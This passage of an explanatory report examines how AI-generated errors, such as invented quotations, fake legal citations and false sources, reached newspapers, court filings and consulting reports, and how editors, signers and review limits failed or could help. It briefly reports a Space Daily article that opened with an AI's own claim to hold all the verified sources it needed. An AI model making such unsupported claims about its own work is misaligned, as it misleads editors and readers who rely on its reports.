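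NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025) describes how the list became notorious after someone posted a photograph of it on social media. The Sun-Times trusted King Features, which apparently trusted Buscaglia to obey its ban on AI. The ban gave Buscaglia a reason not to mention how he had made the list, and it didn't ensure that anyone checked whether the books existed. Searching a library catalogue for each title would have taken a few minutes.

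Editors can miss errors even in very short AI-generated texts. The Daily Beast tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories, where the editor has the source at hand and can read it in minutes. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error still got through despite the experiment's safeguards.

### Reporters who misused a tool

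In other cases, a person wrote the article but included false material from an AI tool. On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer whom an AI agent had apparently attacked in a blog post. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the story quoted. Dupré describes the incident in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

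One of the two reporters, working from bed with a fever, had tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from his source material. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and from that exchange he got a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he used as a quotation. He said that he and his colleague had written the article themselves, and that company policy forbade AI-generated articles. Ars Technica retracted the story and dismissed him.

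A rule that editors must review AI-generated articles would not have covered this story, because the story was not AI-generated. Editors usually trust the quotations in an article they know a reporter wrote. To catch this kind of error, they have to compare the quotations in every article with their sources, or at least ask which quotations have passed through an AI tool.

In April 2026, a reporter for the Liberty Times, a major Taiwanese daily, was covering two campaign events at once. She uploaded a colleague's audio to an AI tool and asked only for a transcript, according to Lingua Sinica's *Taking Liberties with AI* (2026). The tool invented a confrontation between two possible candidates for Taipei city council, and she filed the story without listening to the recording again. The newspaper corrected the story but didn't mention AI in its statement. One of the politicians, Hsu Fu, criticized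 the editors most sharply.

Peter Vandermeersch, a former head of the publisher Mediahuis's Irish business, used ChatGPT and other tools to summarise reports, then published quotations from the summaries in his newsletter without checking them. The Dutch newspaper NRC, which he had once edited, accused him of publishing dozens of false quotations. Seven of the people he had quoted said they had never made the statements, according to VietNamNet's *Nhà báo kỳ cựu bị đình chỉ vì rơi vào ảo giác*. Vandermeersch admitted that he had often warned colleagues against this mistake, so he knew the risk. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases, that the New York Times published an AI summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation.

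Heavy editing can miss invented quotations. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but he later found that 26 of its quotations did not hold up (Rosenbaum, 2026, *I wrote The Future of Truth*). The number of changes suggests that people read the text closely, but book editors work mainly on argument and prose, and publishers often leave fact-checking to the author. An editor can improve the text around a quotation without checking where the quotation came from.

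Invented quotations are probably overrepresented among the known errors in AI-generated articles, because the person quoted can recognize them. Shambaugh knew at once that he hadn't said the words attributed to him. A wrong percentage in an article on household savings may stay online for years because no one can recognize it as false that easily.

### Sites that claimed editors later

Some sites seem to have published AI text without anyone reading it. According to Tobitt's summary of a Futurism investigation, the Brown Brothers Media network laid off dozens of writers and effectively replaced them with AI. In April 2026, an article on its site Space Daily opened with the AI's own message that it had all the verified sources it needed and would now write the article.

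Justin Brown of the company admitted that before May 2026 its sites had used bylines that didn't identify real people. The company has since said that human editors review and approve articles before publication. According to Futurism, the sites still appeared to publish fully AI-generated articles, including personal essays, under the names of editorial teams. Readers can't easily tell from the site whether the company hired editors or only began to mention them.

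This differs from the failure at CNET, which had real editors who could have learned to check more thoroughly. Better checklists and training won't help a site that has no editors.

### How common AI text is

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of American newspapers. It covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June 15 and September 15, 2025. The researchers ran the articles through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, a total of 9.1%.

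The share was 9.3% at papers with a print circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. Weather articles, which often follow a template, had the highest rate of any topic.

False alarms can account for only a small share of the 17,059 articles that Pangram flagged. An independent test found that it wrongly flagged 0.08% of human-written texts, which would be about 150 articles in this sample. The test's independence matters because two of the researchers on the study developed Pangram. When Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with another detector on 1,000 articles, the two agreed on 88% of them. Most of the disagreements were over articles that Pangram had labelled as AI text.

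To measure disclosure, the researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven articles disclosed the use of AI. The researchers found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers, and two had policies that prohibited AI.

The project's website, AI News Audit (2025), added articles up to June 12, 2026 and rescored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram, but its announcement gave no new overall share. Other estimates from 2026 measure different things. Pew Research Center (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 9% of a random sample of English-language web pages in June, though the sample included older pages. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the marketing agency Graphite that nearly 50% of online news articles, blog posts and listicles are AI-generated. Many of those are probably marketing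 articles rather than journalism, which would help explain why the estimate is five times the newspaper figure.

None of these figures measures how well anyone edited the text. Suppose two editors receive the chatbot's article about the swimming pool, which gives the wrong closing date. The first checks every claim against its source, corrects the date and changes nothing else. A detector would still label the article AI-generated, because the chatbot wrote nearly every sentence. The second rewrites the whole article in the newspaper's style but never opens a source, so the wrong date remains. A detector might well label that version mixed or human-written.

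Russell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from a mixed label what role AI played. Detectors also miss AI use that doesn't shape the wording. In a survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, 56% of UK journalists used AI professionally at least once a week, most often for transcription or captioning. If a reporter writes up a faulty transcript in her own words, as the Liberty Times reporter may have done, a detector is unlikely to flag the article.

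Factual errors are better evidence of how well the articles were edited. The researchers manually reviewed 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quotation or an incorrect statistic, in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5% of those labelled human-written. With samples this small, the true rates could differ from these figures by several percentage points, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. It may partly reflect where the articles came from, since small newspapers use more AI and probably also have fewer editors.

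### What journalists say about checking

Journalists seem to agree that people should check AI copy. Dutch journalists interviewed for *On Controlled Change* (2025) regarded verifying information and consulting human sources as a fundamental part of their work that AI could not yet replicate. Media Helping Media, summarising another study, reports that almost every newsroom agreed that a human should check AI-generated content before publication. It also reports that AI had not saved time in the way many had hoped, and that senior editors and copy editors, who were often already busy, now had to read AI text line by line for mistakes.

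*The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026) draws on 13 interviews with four managers and five journalists at Norway's largest news organisations, conducted before and after the 2025 parliamentary election. All four organisations required a human to approve AI-generated content before publication, and required any exceptions to be clearly marked. The manager at the tabloid Dagbladet said reporters must know the story they put into the AI and carefully review everything that comes out.

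Another tabloid, VG, also set a target for using AI. It required its journalists to take every new idea to an AI service before a colleague. The company regularly measured how many of them were using AI at the same time. The share reached a record 60% during the election, and the goal was 80%. Time spent checking drafts does not help meet that target, and a reporter may use AI for a story she could have written herself in less time than it takes to check the AI's draft. The study doesn't show whether this happened at VG.

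Managers at VG and Dagbladet also said their organisations needed to tolerate more errors from AI while they experimented. The manager at the broadcaster TV2, however, considered two or three errors in every story unacceptable. Such a standard helps editors only if they have enough time to meet it.

VG is probably not the only newsroom that measures use more closely than accuracy. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes a survey of 448 newsrooms in which efficiency was the most common measure of success with AI, and 42% reported saving time.

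Reisjå and Løvlie also warn of a "Catch-22" in which newsrooms depend on journalists' expertise to find AI errors but may weaken that expertise by using AI extensively. Bainbridge made much the same argument about plant operators. The Norwegian study supports the warning with interviews rather than tests of skill, and Reisjå was on leave from one of the four organisations when she carried out the study.

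An editor who approves a finished article can't see everything AI did to shape it. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Many journalists set up AI tools to suit their own work, and these tools influenced which sources and perspectives they came across before writing. If a reporter's tool never suggests contacting a relevant source, such as a swimming club, the editor sees an accurate article that leaves that source out. Interviewees mostly treated such gaps as technical problems that better prompts or models would solve.

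### The case for AI drafting

Publishers argue that AI drafting gives reporters more time to report. Chris Quinn, editor of Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025 and filled the job in January 2026. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), he planned for the specialist to use a chatbot to turn reporters' material into articles, and then to fact-check them. He hoped reporters would spend more time gathering information and less typing.

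This makes checking easier than it was at CNET, because the specialist can compare the draft with a reporter's notes and ask the reporter about anything unclear. Even so, Tobitt reports that in September 2026 Cleveland.com published a story under the name of a reporter who was on her honeymoon and had neither written nor reviewed it. The site replaced her name with that of its "Express Desk", which uses AI tools and says that staff review and edit the results.

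Dagbladet's manager made a similar case for a tool that turns another outlet's story into a draft within seconds. A reporter then fixes the draft and posts it. These stories were often the day's most read, and some reporters wrote three in an evening alongside their own journalism. One Dagbladet journalist confirmed that he now had more time for his own projects. The check is quick because the reporter needs to compare the draft with only one source. But if that source is a Daily Mail story, the comparison won't reveal any errors in the original.

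The news agency Reuters uses AI for an even narrower task, publishing financial alerts. *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Reuters can publish some alerts in six to eight seconds and requires its journalists to verify AI-generated claims before publication. In that time, a journalist could check one figure against a company's announcement but do little more. Kennedy adds that traders quickly notice and react to wrong information, so Reuters learns of its mistakes sooner than most publishers do. Without an error rate, it is hard to say how well the checks work.

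*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) provides some direct evidence, on a tiny scale, of editors repairing AI copy successfully. Two professional television journalists made six short news videos over four weeks with an AI tool that drafted scripts. They had to edit "about half" of the AI scripts for clarity, correctness and smooth language. The researchers listed 14 remaining issues in the videos, none of them false statements, and attributed nine to AI, including unnecessary dialogue and awkward phrases.

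The Norwegian newsrooms succeeded in a different way, by holding back. Before the election, TV2, Dagbladet and VG had all planned chatbots to answer readers' questions about politics, with no way for anyone to check the answers before readers saw them. The newsrooms scaled down or shelved most of these plans during early testing.

### Politico's contract on human oversight

Journalists at Politico had a way to enforce human oversight of AI because their union had negotiated a contract that required it. The contract also required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's jobs, Press Gazette reports.

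Politico's dispute with its journalists' union concerned two AI tools. One published live summaries during the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate, and the other built reports for paying subscribers, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The union filed grievances in August 2024. On November 26, 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had violated the contract by failing to give notice and by launching tools that worked without human oversight.

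The arbitrator wrote that "AI is the clear winner" if speed is the goal and accuracy and accountability are sacrificed for it, according to Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. But he found that AI, as Politico had used it, could not yet match people when accuracy and accountability were required. Politico's chief executive and its editor-in-chief said they respected the decision. The company later agreed to shut down both products, according to the union's account in *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

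Live summaries are difficult to oversee because checking them delays publication. The arbitrator's ruling on Politico's summaries doesn't settle how much checking would have been enough. If an editor had looked at each summary for five seconds before publishing it, the arbitrator would have had to decide whether that counted as oversight.

### When EU law requires a label

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text to disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood (2026).

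The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on July 20 that explain what counts as human review and editorial control. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text, and must at least check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the substance, and uses it.

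| Enough to avoid a label | Not enough |
|---|---|
| An editor-in-chief exercises editorial control over an AI summary, and the newspaper's publisher holds editorial responsibility | An editor corrects only the grammar after another AI system has reviewed the article |
| Colleagues at a research centre peer-review an AI-assisted academic blog, and the centre takes responsibility for it | A website has an editorial policy but nobody examines the article |
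| A person reviews an AI translation of an article that a human wrote, and someone holds editorial responsibility for it | An editor approves the text without engaging with its substance |

If an editor approves the swimming-pool article and the site then uses AI to rewrite it for younger readers, the new version counts as AI-generated, so the site has to have someone review it again or label it. A newsroom that produces five versions of each story for different audiences has five texts to review or label.

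The duty doesn't apply to private correspondence, internal documents, novels, or most advertisements and product descriptions. It covers an AI-drafted report for investors on a listed company's website, but not an AI-drafted briefing that a consultancy sends to one client. Publishers must label unreviewed AI text they publish on or after August 2, even if they generated it earlier, but they don't need to label text they published before that date.

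A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

A publisher may have a commercial reason to avoid labelling an article as AI-generated. The AI manager at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK said readers tended to become sceptical when they learned that AI had been involved. The label applies only to text that nobody reviewed, so a publisher can avoid it by paying for a proper review, but it is cheaper to claim a review that took a few seconds. An unlabelled article may therefore be a reporter's own work or an AI draft that an editor approved.

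A review can also meet the definition even if it misses errors. If CNET's editors examined the substance of the compound-interest article and missed the mistake, a similar article in the EU today might still qualify for the exemption. An authority that suspected the editor hadn't reviewed the substance would need evidence of what the editor did, which the published text alone can't provide. The Commission allows media companies to rely on their existing editorial processes and standards to qualify for the exemption, and recommends that other publishers consider signing a code of practice.

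## Signing off and answering for missed errors

Under the EU rule, a publisher can leave the label off a reviewed AI article only if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Lawyers, auditors and consultants have long taken responsibility for work that others drafted, usually by signing it. Since 2023, many of them have had to explain in public how AI errors got into work they had signed.

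### What a signature commits a professional to

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, her arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The rule requires her to have checked the law but not to be right about it, so a court can penalise her for citing an invented case that she never tried to find.

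Her duty is the same whether she, a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote the draft, and buying a specialist tool doesn't change it. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes a case in which a lawyer used CoCounsel, an AI product for lawyers. The federal appeals court in that case said in April 2026 that the risk of errors remained even with tools from trusted providers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that put the hallucination rate of such research tools at 17% to 33%, though current versions may do better.

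An auditor who signs an opinion on a company's accounts confirms that she has enough evidence to be reasonably sure they contain no material misstatement. In the UK, the partner who led the audit signs in her own name on behalf of the firm. International auditing standards make her responsible for the quality of the whole audit, including her assistants' work.

Some accounting firms have a similar rule for everything they send to clients. Sergio de la Fe of RSM told Accounting Today that the firm's written policy is that "all deliverables are the product of individuals who create them". The firm can trace any AI output to a particular professional, who is responsible for it.

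Management consultants need no licence, and a consulting report may carry only the firm's name. The firm's duties to its client depend mostly on their contract, and the people who wrote the report answer mainly to their employer. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell who, if anyone, personally vouched for the report.

Responsibility stays with the signer because the signature lets other people rely on the work without repeating the checks. If a lawyer could excuse an invented case by blaming the chatbot, a judge would have to look up every citation in every brief. The supplier probably knows more about the tool's error rate than the signer does, which makes the rule hard on signers in one respect. But the signer or her firm decides whether to use the tool, and can check the result before anyone relies on it.

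### Invented cases in court filings

The first widely known case was Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim in New York against an airline. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting brief without reading the cases it cited, six of which didn't exist. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and, according to Vaquill, found that both men had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements to the court.

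Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious law firms, had far more people to check its work. On April 9, 2026, it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. Nine days later, senior partner Andrew Dietderich wrote to the judge to apologise for AI hallucinations in the motion.

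Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026) describes the firm's rules. Lawyers had to take two training modules on AI, and the firm tracked who completed them. In its office manual, the firm told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". A separate policy required a review of legal citations, regardless of how lawyers had produced them.

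Dietderich wrote that those who prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy, and that the citation review had then missed the false citations. The review had also missed other errors that seemed to come at least partly from manual mistakes. This suggests that the review was generally weak, since the fluency of AI text can't explain why someone overlooked an ordinary slip in a volume number.

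The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that Boies Schiller pointed out inaccurate citations of regulations and case law. The motion had also misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. Sullivan & Cromwell could have found these errors by comparing the motion with the cases and the code, as its own rules required. Its letter listed about 40 corrections to the motion and related documents, some of them trivial. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell rechecked all its filings in the matter and found no further errors that it attributed to AI. The firm also said it was considering changes to its training and review.

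In June 2025, the High Court in England ruled on two cases together and warned that policies and training were not enough. In one, a solicitor had relied on research his client did with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. In the other, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases and denied using AI to find them.

The judges said lawyers must check AI research even if someone else did it, just as they must check a trainee's work. They told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure this, and said the court would ask in future cases whether they had. Possible penalties ranged from public criticism to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

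False citations have continued to reach English courts. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had invented. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor also cited an imaginary case, and that two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". According to the Guardian, most of the year's errors came from people representing themselves, and a warning to lawyers may never reach them.

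### What the count of court cases includes

Most figures on this problem come from a public database that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin started in 2025. It contained 2,334 cases worldwide on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The previous December, it contained about 712.

The total in Charlotin's database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. The database includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Many entries are warnings rather than penalties. The database omits false citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but never wrote about. It is most complete for the United States, where court records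 are easier to get.

Of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill analysed in October 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, which a running total can't show because it can only go up. There were 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by November 23, a pace that would bring it to about 200. The later figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, but he told Robert he thinks the decline is real and attributes it largely to better AI tools.

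### Invented sources in consulting reports

In December 2024 the Australian government's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The department agreed to let Deloitte use an AI tool to analyse the system's code, but the errors that made Deloitte's report notorious came from a more routine use of AI.

Deloitte explained this in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Just before issuing the report, the team used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations from a list of sources. Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to check AI output against source materials. Someone reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

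| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 1 | The client's list of "formatting issues" includes links in the footnotes that don't work |
| July 4 | Date of the final report |
| August 22 | A newspaper asks Deloitte about four academic sources that appear to be incorrect |
| August 27 | The client passes on questions about an invented court quotation and asks a Deloitte partner for a "personal assurance" that the corrected report will be verified |
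| September 2 | Deloitte tells the finance department that AI tools caused citation errors |
| October 3 | A corrected version appears on the client's website |

Deloitte's team had the best opportunity to find the errors. It had given the AI a complete list of sources, so it could have compared the finished citations with that list and investigated any additions. The client also came close to finding them. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that one of its staff found faulty links in eleven footnotes. A dead link doesn't prove that a source is invented, since web pages move and addresses get cut off. But because the links were treated as a formatting problem, nobody had to ask whether the sources existed.

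Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, raised the alarm about Deloitte's report after it was published. Tadros and Karp's *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (2025) reports that the first version had a dozen references to two nonexistent reports by the same law professor. It also quoted two paragraphs of a judgment that did not exist. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that on the day the story broke, Deloitte told its client the problems were "limited to the footnotes and reference list only". Deloitte had not yet found the invented quotation, so it was vouching for the report a second time without having checked it fully.

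The department said the corrections didn't affect the report's recommendations. Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations based on an AI analysis that Deloitte had not at first disclosed. His evidence is stronger against the citations than against the analysis. A false footnote doesn't show that the code review was wrong, though it gives readers a reason to doubt how carefully Deloitte checked the parts they can't see.

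Deloitte refunded A$97,587, or 22% of the contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the finance department began reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier. By then Deloitte also faced questions about invented research in a report for a Canadian provincial government.

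EY Canada's study of fraud in loyalty schemes had no client to check it. The 44-page document, published in late 2025, listed two partners and a senior manager as its authors, and EY's consultants used it to market their cybersecurity services. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that almost all the web addresses in the study's list of sources were broken or fake, and that more than half of the titles didn't match real sources. GPTZero sells a tool for detecting such errors, but it published its findings source by source, so others can check them.

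Any of the three authors could have noticed one of the errors by reading the report from start to finish, without opening any source. In the summary, all the world's loyalty points were worth $200 billion, and 30% to 50% of them went unused. On page 10, the unused points alone were worth $200 billion, which would make the total at least $400 billion.

EY withdrew the study in 2026 and said it was reviewing how the study came to be published, according to BIIA's *EY removes loyalty rewards study after AI hallucinations found*. EY also stressed that the study was not connected to any client work. That limits the firm's liability, but others had already relied on the study. GPTZero reports that a Canberra Times article citing it had appeared in more than 60 Australian newspapers.

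### The moral crumple zone

Deloitte's internal review reportedly traced the problems to human error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that such explanations can be unfair when people work with automated systems. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the failure takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

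One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators who misunderstood the situation received much of the blame, though designers had decided what the panel would show them. Elish argued that control in such systems is spread over many people, while the legal system and the public still look for one person who was in charge.

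The people who signed the false filings and reports mostly had more control than those operators. LoDuca could have looked up six cases in under an hour. Sullivan & Cromwell was working on an emergency motion, but it is a large firm and its rules already required the check. Its opponents found the errors with ordinary legal research. EY was publishing marketing material and could presumably have waited another week.

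Deloitte also had the time and money to check its footnotes, but it failed to make sure that someone did so properly. The report had at least 138 footnotes, and checking them at five minutes each would take about 11.5 hours. If an hour of staff time cost A$300, the check would cost A$3,450, less than 1% of the contract's value. The last week was tight, with one day for final changes before delivery, but the project had been running for six months.

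Elish's argument fits individuals better than firms. A partner left Deloitte over the errors, according to Media Dragon (2025). If that partner had asked a colleague to check the citations and had reason to believe the colleague had done it, the colleague was partly at fault, and so was whoever decided how much time to allow. Greens senator Barbara Pocock replied that "removing one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture. Blame can also fall on people with even less power. A Colorado lawyer who had filed invented cases falsely blamed a legal intern, and the court suspended the lawyer.

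Requiring a signature makes this less likely, because it places responsibility on someone senior enough to insist on a check. The English High Court went further by saying it would question the leaders of firms and chambers. Some US judges have begun to criticise lawyers who worked on the same case but didn't make the error, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026).

These protections fail if the signer has too much to sign. Suppose a partner has to approve four briefs a day, each citing 30 cases. At five minutes per case, checking the citations would take her ten hours a day. If the firm gives her no help and won't move the deadlines, she can either refuse to sign or accept a risk she can't reduce. This is close to Elish's crumple zone and to Woods's double bind, in which a person is responsible for decisions she isn't really free to overrule. Court decisions rarely show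 whether a lawyer was in this position, because they concern one filing and not the rest of the lawyer's workload that week.

### Whether accountability makes people check better

Holding someone responsible for an error is partly meant to make the next person more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this idea in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students did a simulated flying task with a computer aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave wrong advice. Those who expected to have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer problems and followed less of the wrong advice than those who didn't have to answer for anything.

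In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference to their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so the researchers' instruction may have added little. Similarly, a lawyer who already signs court filings under Rule 11 may not check them more carefully if her firm adds another form.

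Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and found that it encourages careful thought mainly when people know beforehand that they will have to explain how they reached their decision to someone well informed who cares about accuracy and whose opinion they don't know. If they already know what that person wants to hear, they tend to say it. A director who praises an analyst for fast briefings may therefore hold the analyst accountable without getting more careful checking.

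The evidence with generative AI is less direct. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who had money at stake and got immediate feedback rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they didn't have to justify themselves to anyone.

Signing a document may do little by itself. A well-known 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues claimed that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top before starting. The researchers later failed to reproduce the effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 over evidence that some of the data were fabricated.

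Court penalties are a larger test, but they are harder to interpret. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped that the publicity around Mata would deter other lawyers from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that hope naive. Vaquill counted 14 US cases involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12. Penalties clearly didn't stop the problem, but they may have reduced it, because many more lawyers were using AI. If the number of AI-assisted filings tripled between 2025 and 2026, for example, the share that led to a case fell even though the number of cases rose by about three quarters.

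Most of the fines are small. Only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a sum of more than a dollar, and the median of those is $3,000. Suppose a lawyer who charges $400 an hour needs two and a half hours to look up the 30 cases in a brief, so the check costs $1,000. If a $3,000 fine were the only risk, she would expect to save money by skipping the check unless she thought the chance of a fine was above one in three. She could also lose clients or her reputation, and 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction, but these risks are easier to ignore before anything has gone wrong.

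Courts also use penalties to encourage honesty after an error is found. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. That gives lawyers a reason to admit errors quickly, which limits the harm, but does little to make them check beforehand.

Some lawyers have corrected only the part of an error that was easy to see. An Oregon lawyer deleted invented cases from a brief but left in the legal claims they were supposed to support, which the court called a coverup. In November 2026 a Delaware court dealt with a lawyer who had removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false statements of law (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*).

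If Charlotin is right that better tools explain most of the decline in 2026, the decline is weak evidence that lawyers now check more carefully. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. An analysis of 3,609 errors in US cases, reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), classed 53% as invented citations and 26% as misrepresentations of real cases. A lawyer can't find the misrepresentations just by searching for the case's name.

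## Keeping the check effective

A lawyer needs more time to read every case cited in a brief than to search for each case's name, and the threat of a fine doesn't give her that time. Her firm can limit how much she reviews, set aside time for it, change what she sees first, or give her a second reader or a better tool. Each remedy addresses only some causes of weak checking.

### Capping a reviewer's workload

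US law limits how many slides one person may examine in a day when screening Pap tests, which involves checking cervical cells under a microscope for signs of cancer. The job resembles checking AI output because most slides are normal and a report that misses an abnormality looks just like a correct one. Under the federal regulations published online in eCFR, a screener may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours across all laboratories, and laboratories may not use that figure as a target. Examining 100 slides must take at least eight hours, so someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based partly on rechecking 10% of the screener's negative cases, and reassess it at least every six months.

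*Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) traces the cap to a 1987 Wall Street Journal report on "Pap mills", laboratories that gave screeners a reason to rush. Some paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

The number has a weak basis. Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), attributes it to expert consensus. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, gives daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia and 32 in the UK. There is better evidence that speed affects accuracy. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* cites research in which cutting the time per slide from 5 minutes to 3.7 raised false negatives from 3.8% to 7.0%. Those speeds equal 96 and 130 slides in eight hours, so a laboratory would need about a third more screening time to work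 at the slower pace.

A cap is hard to enforce unless the records make breaches easy to see. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories, told Paxton that he had never known one to catch its own breach of the limit. He found breaches with a calculator, because the laboratories' forms made it hard to compare slides with hours. The laboratory then had to rescreen everything the person had examined that day. He also estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had the legal maximum as their personal limit, which suggests that few supervisors were adjusting it.

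In 2003 the FDA approved an imaging system that picks out the parts of a slide a screener should look at, and limited screeners using it to 200 slides a day. In 2010 it clarified that looking at only those parts counts as half a slide, and that following this with a full examination counts as one and a half. A screener who sees something suspicious and examines the whole slide therefore uses three times as much of her daily limit as one who passes it.

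A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology (2012) recommended fully examining at least 15% of machine-assisted slides. It also recommended an average of no more than 70 slides a day, at most seven hours of screening in an eight-hour shift, and compulsory breaks. Elsheikh (2015) wrote that the workloads the FDA had approved might put patients at risk. New York State proposed revisions to its own workload rule in August 2026 (Wadsworth Center, *Pathology Proposed Revisions*).

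An equivalent rule for documents would need a unit of work, because a market report takes longer to check than a one-page note. Gutierrez converts the rule for slides into minutes: 4.8 for a full examination, 2.4 for a look at the selected parts and 7.2 for both. A consultancy could allow 30 minutes to check a progress note, 45 for a market report and 90 for a briefing based on a sixty-page document. A reviewer with six hours could then check twelve notes, eight reports or four briefings.

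The firm would also have to log her hours and let her send back any work over the limit. Sending work back is the harder step, because a consultancy that limits its reviewers' workload may lose clients to one that doesn't. US laboratories don't have this problem with the slide limit because it applies to all of them.

### Budgeting review time before commissioning the work

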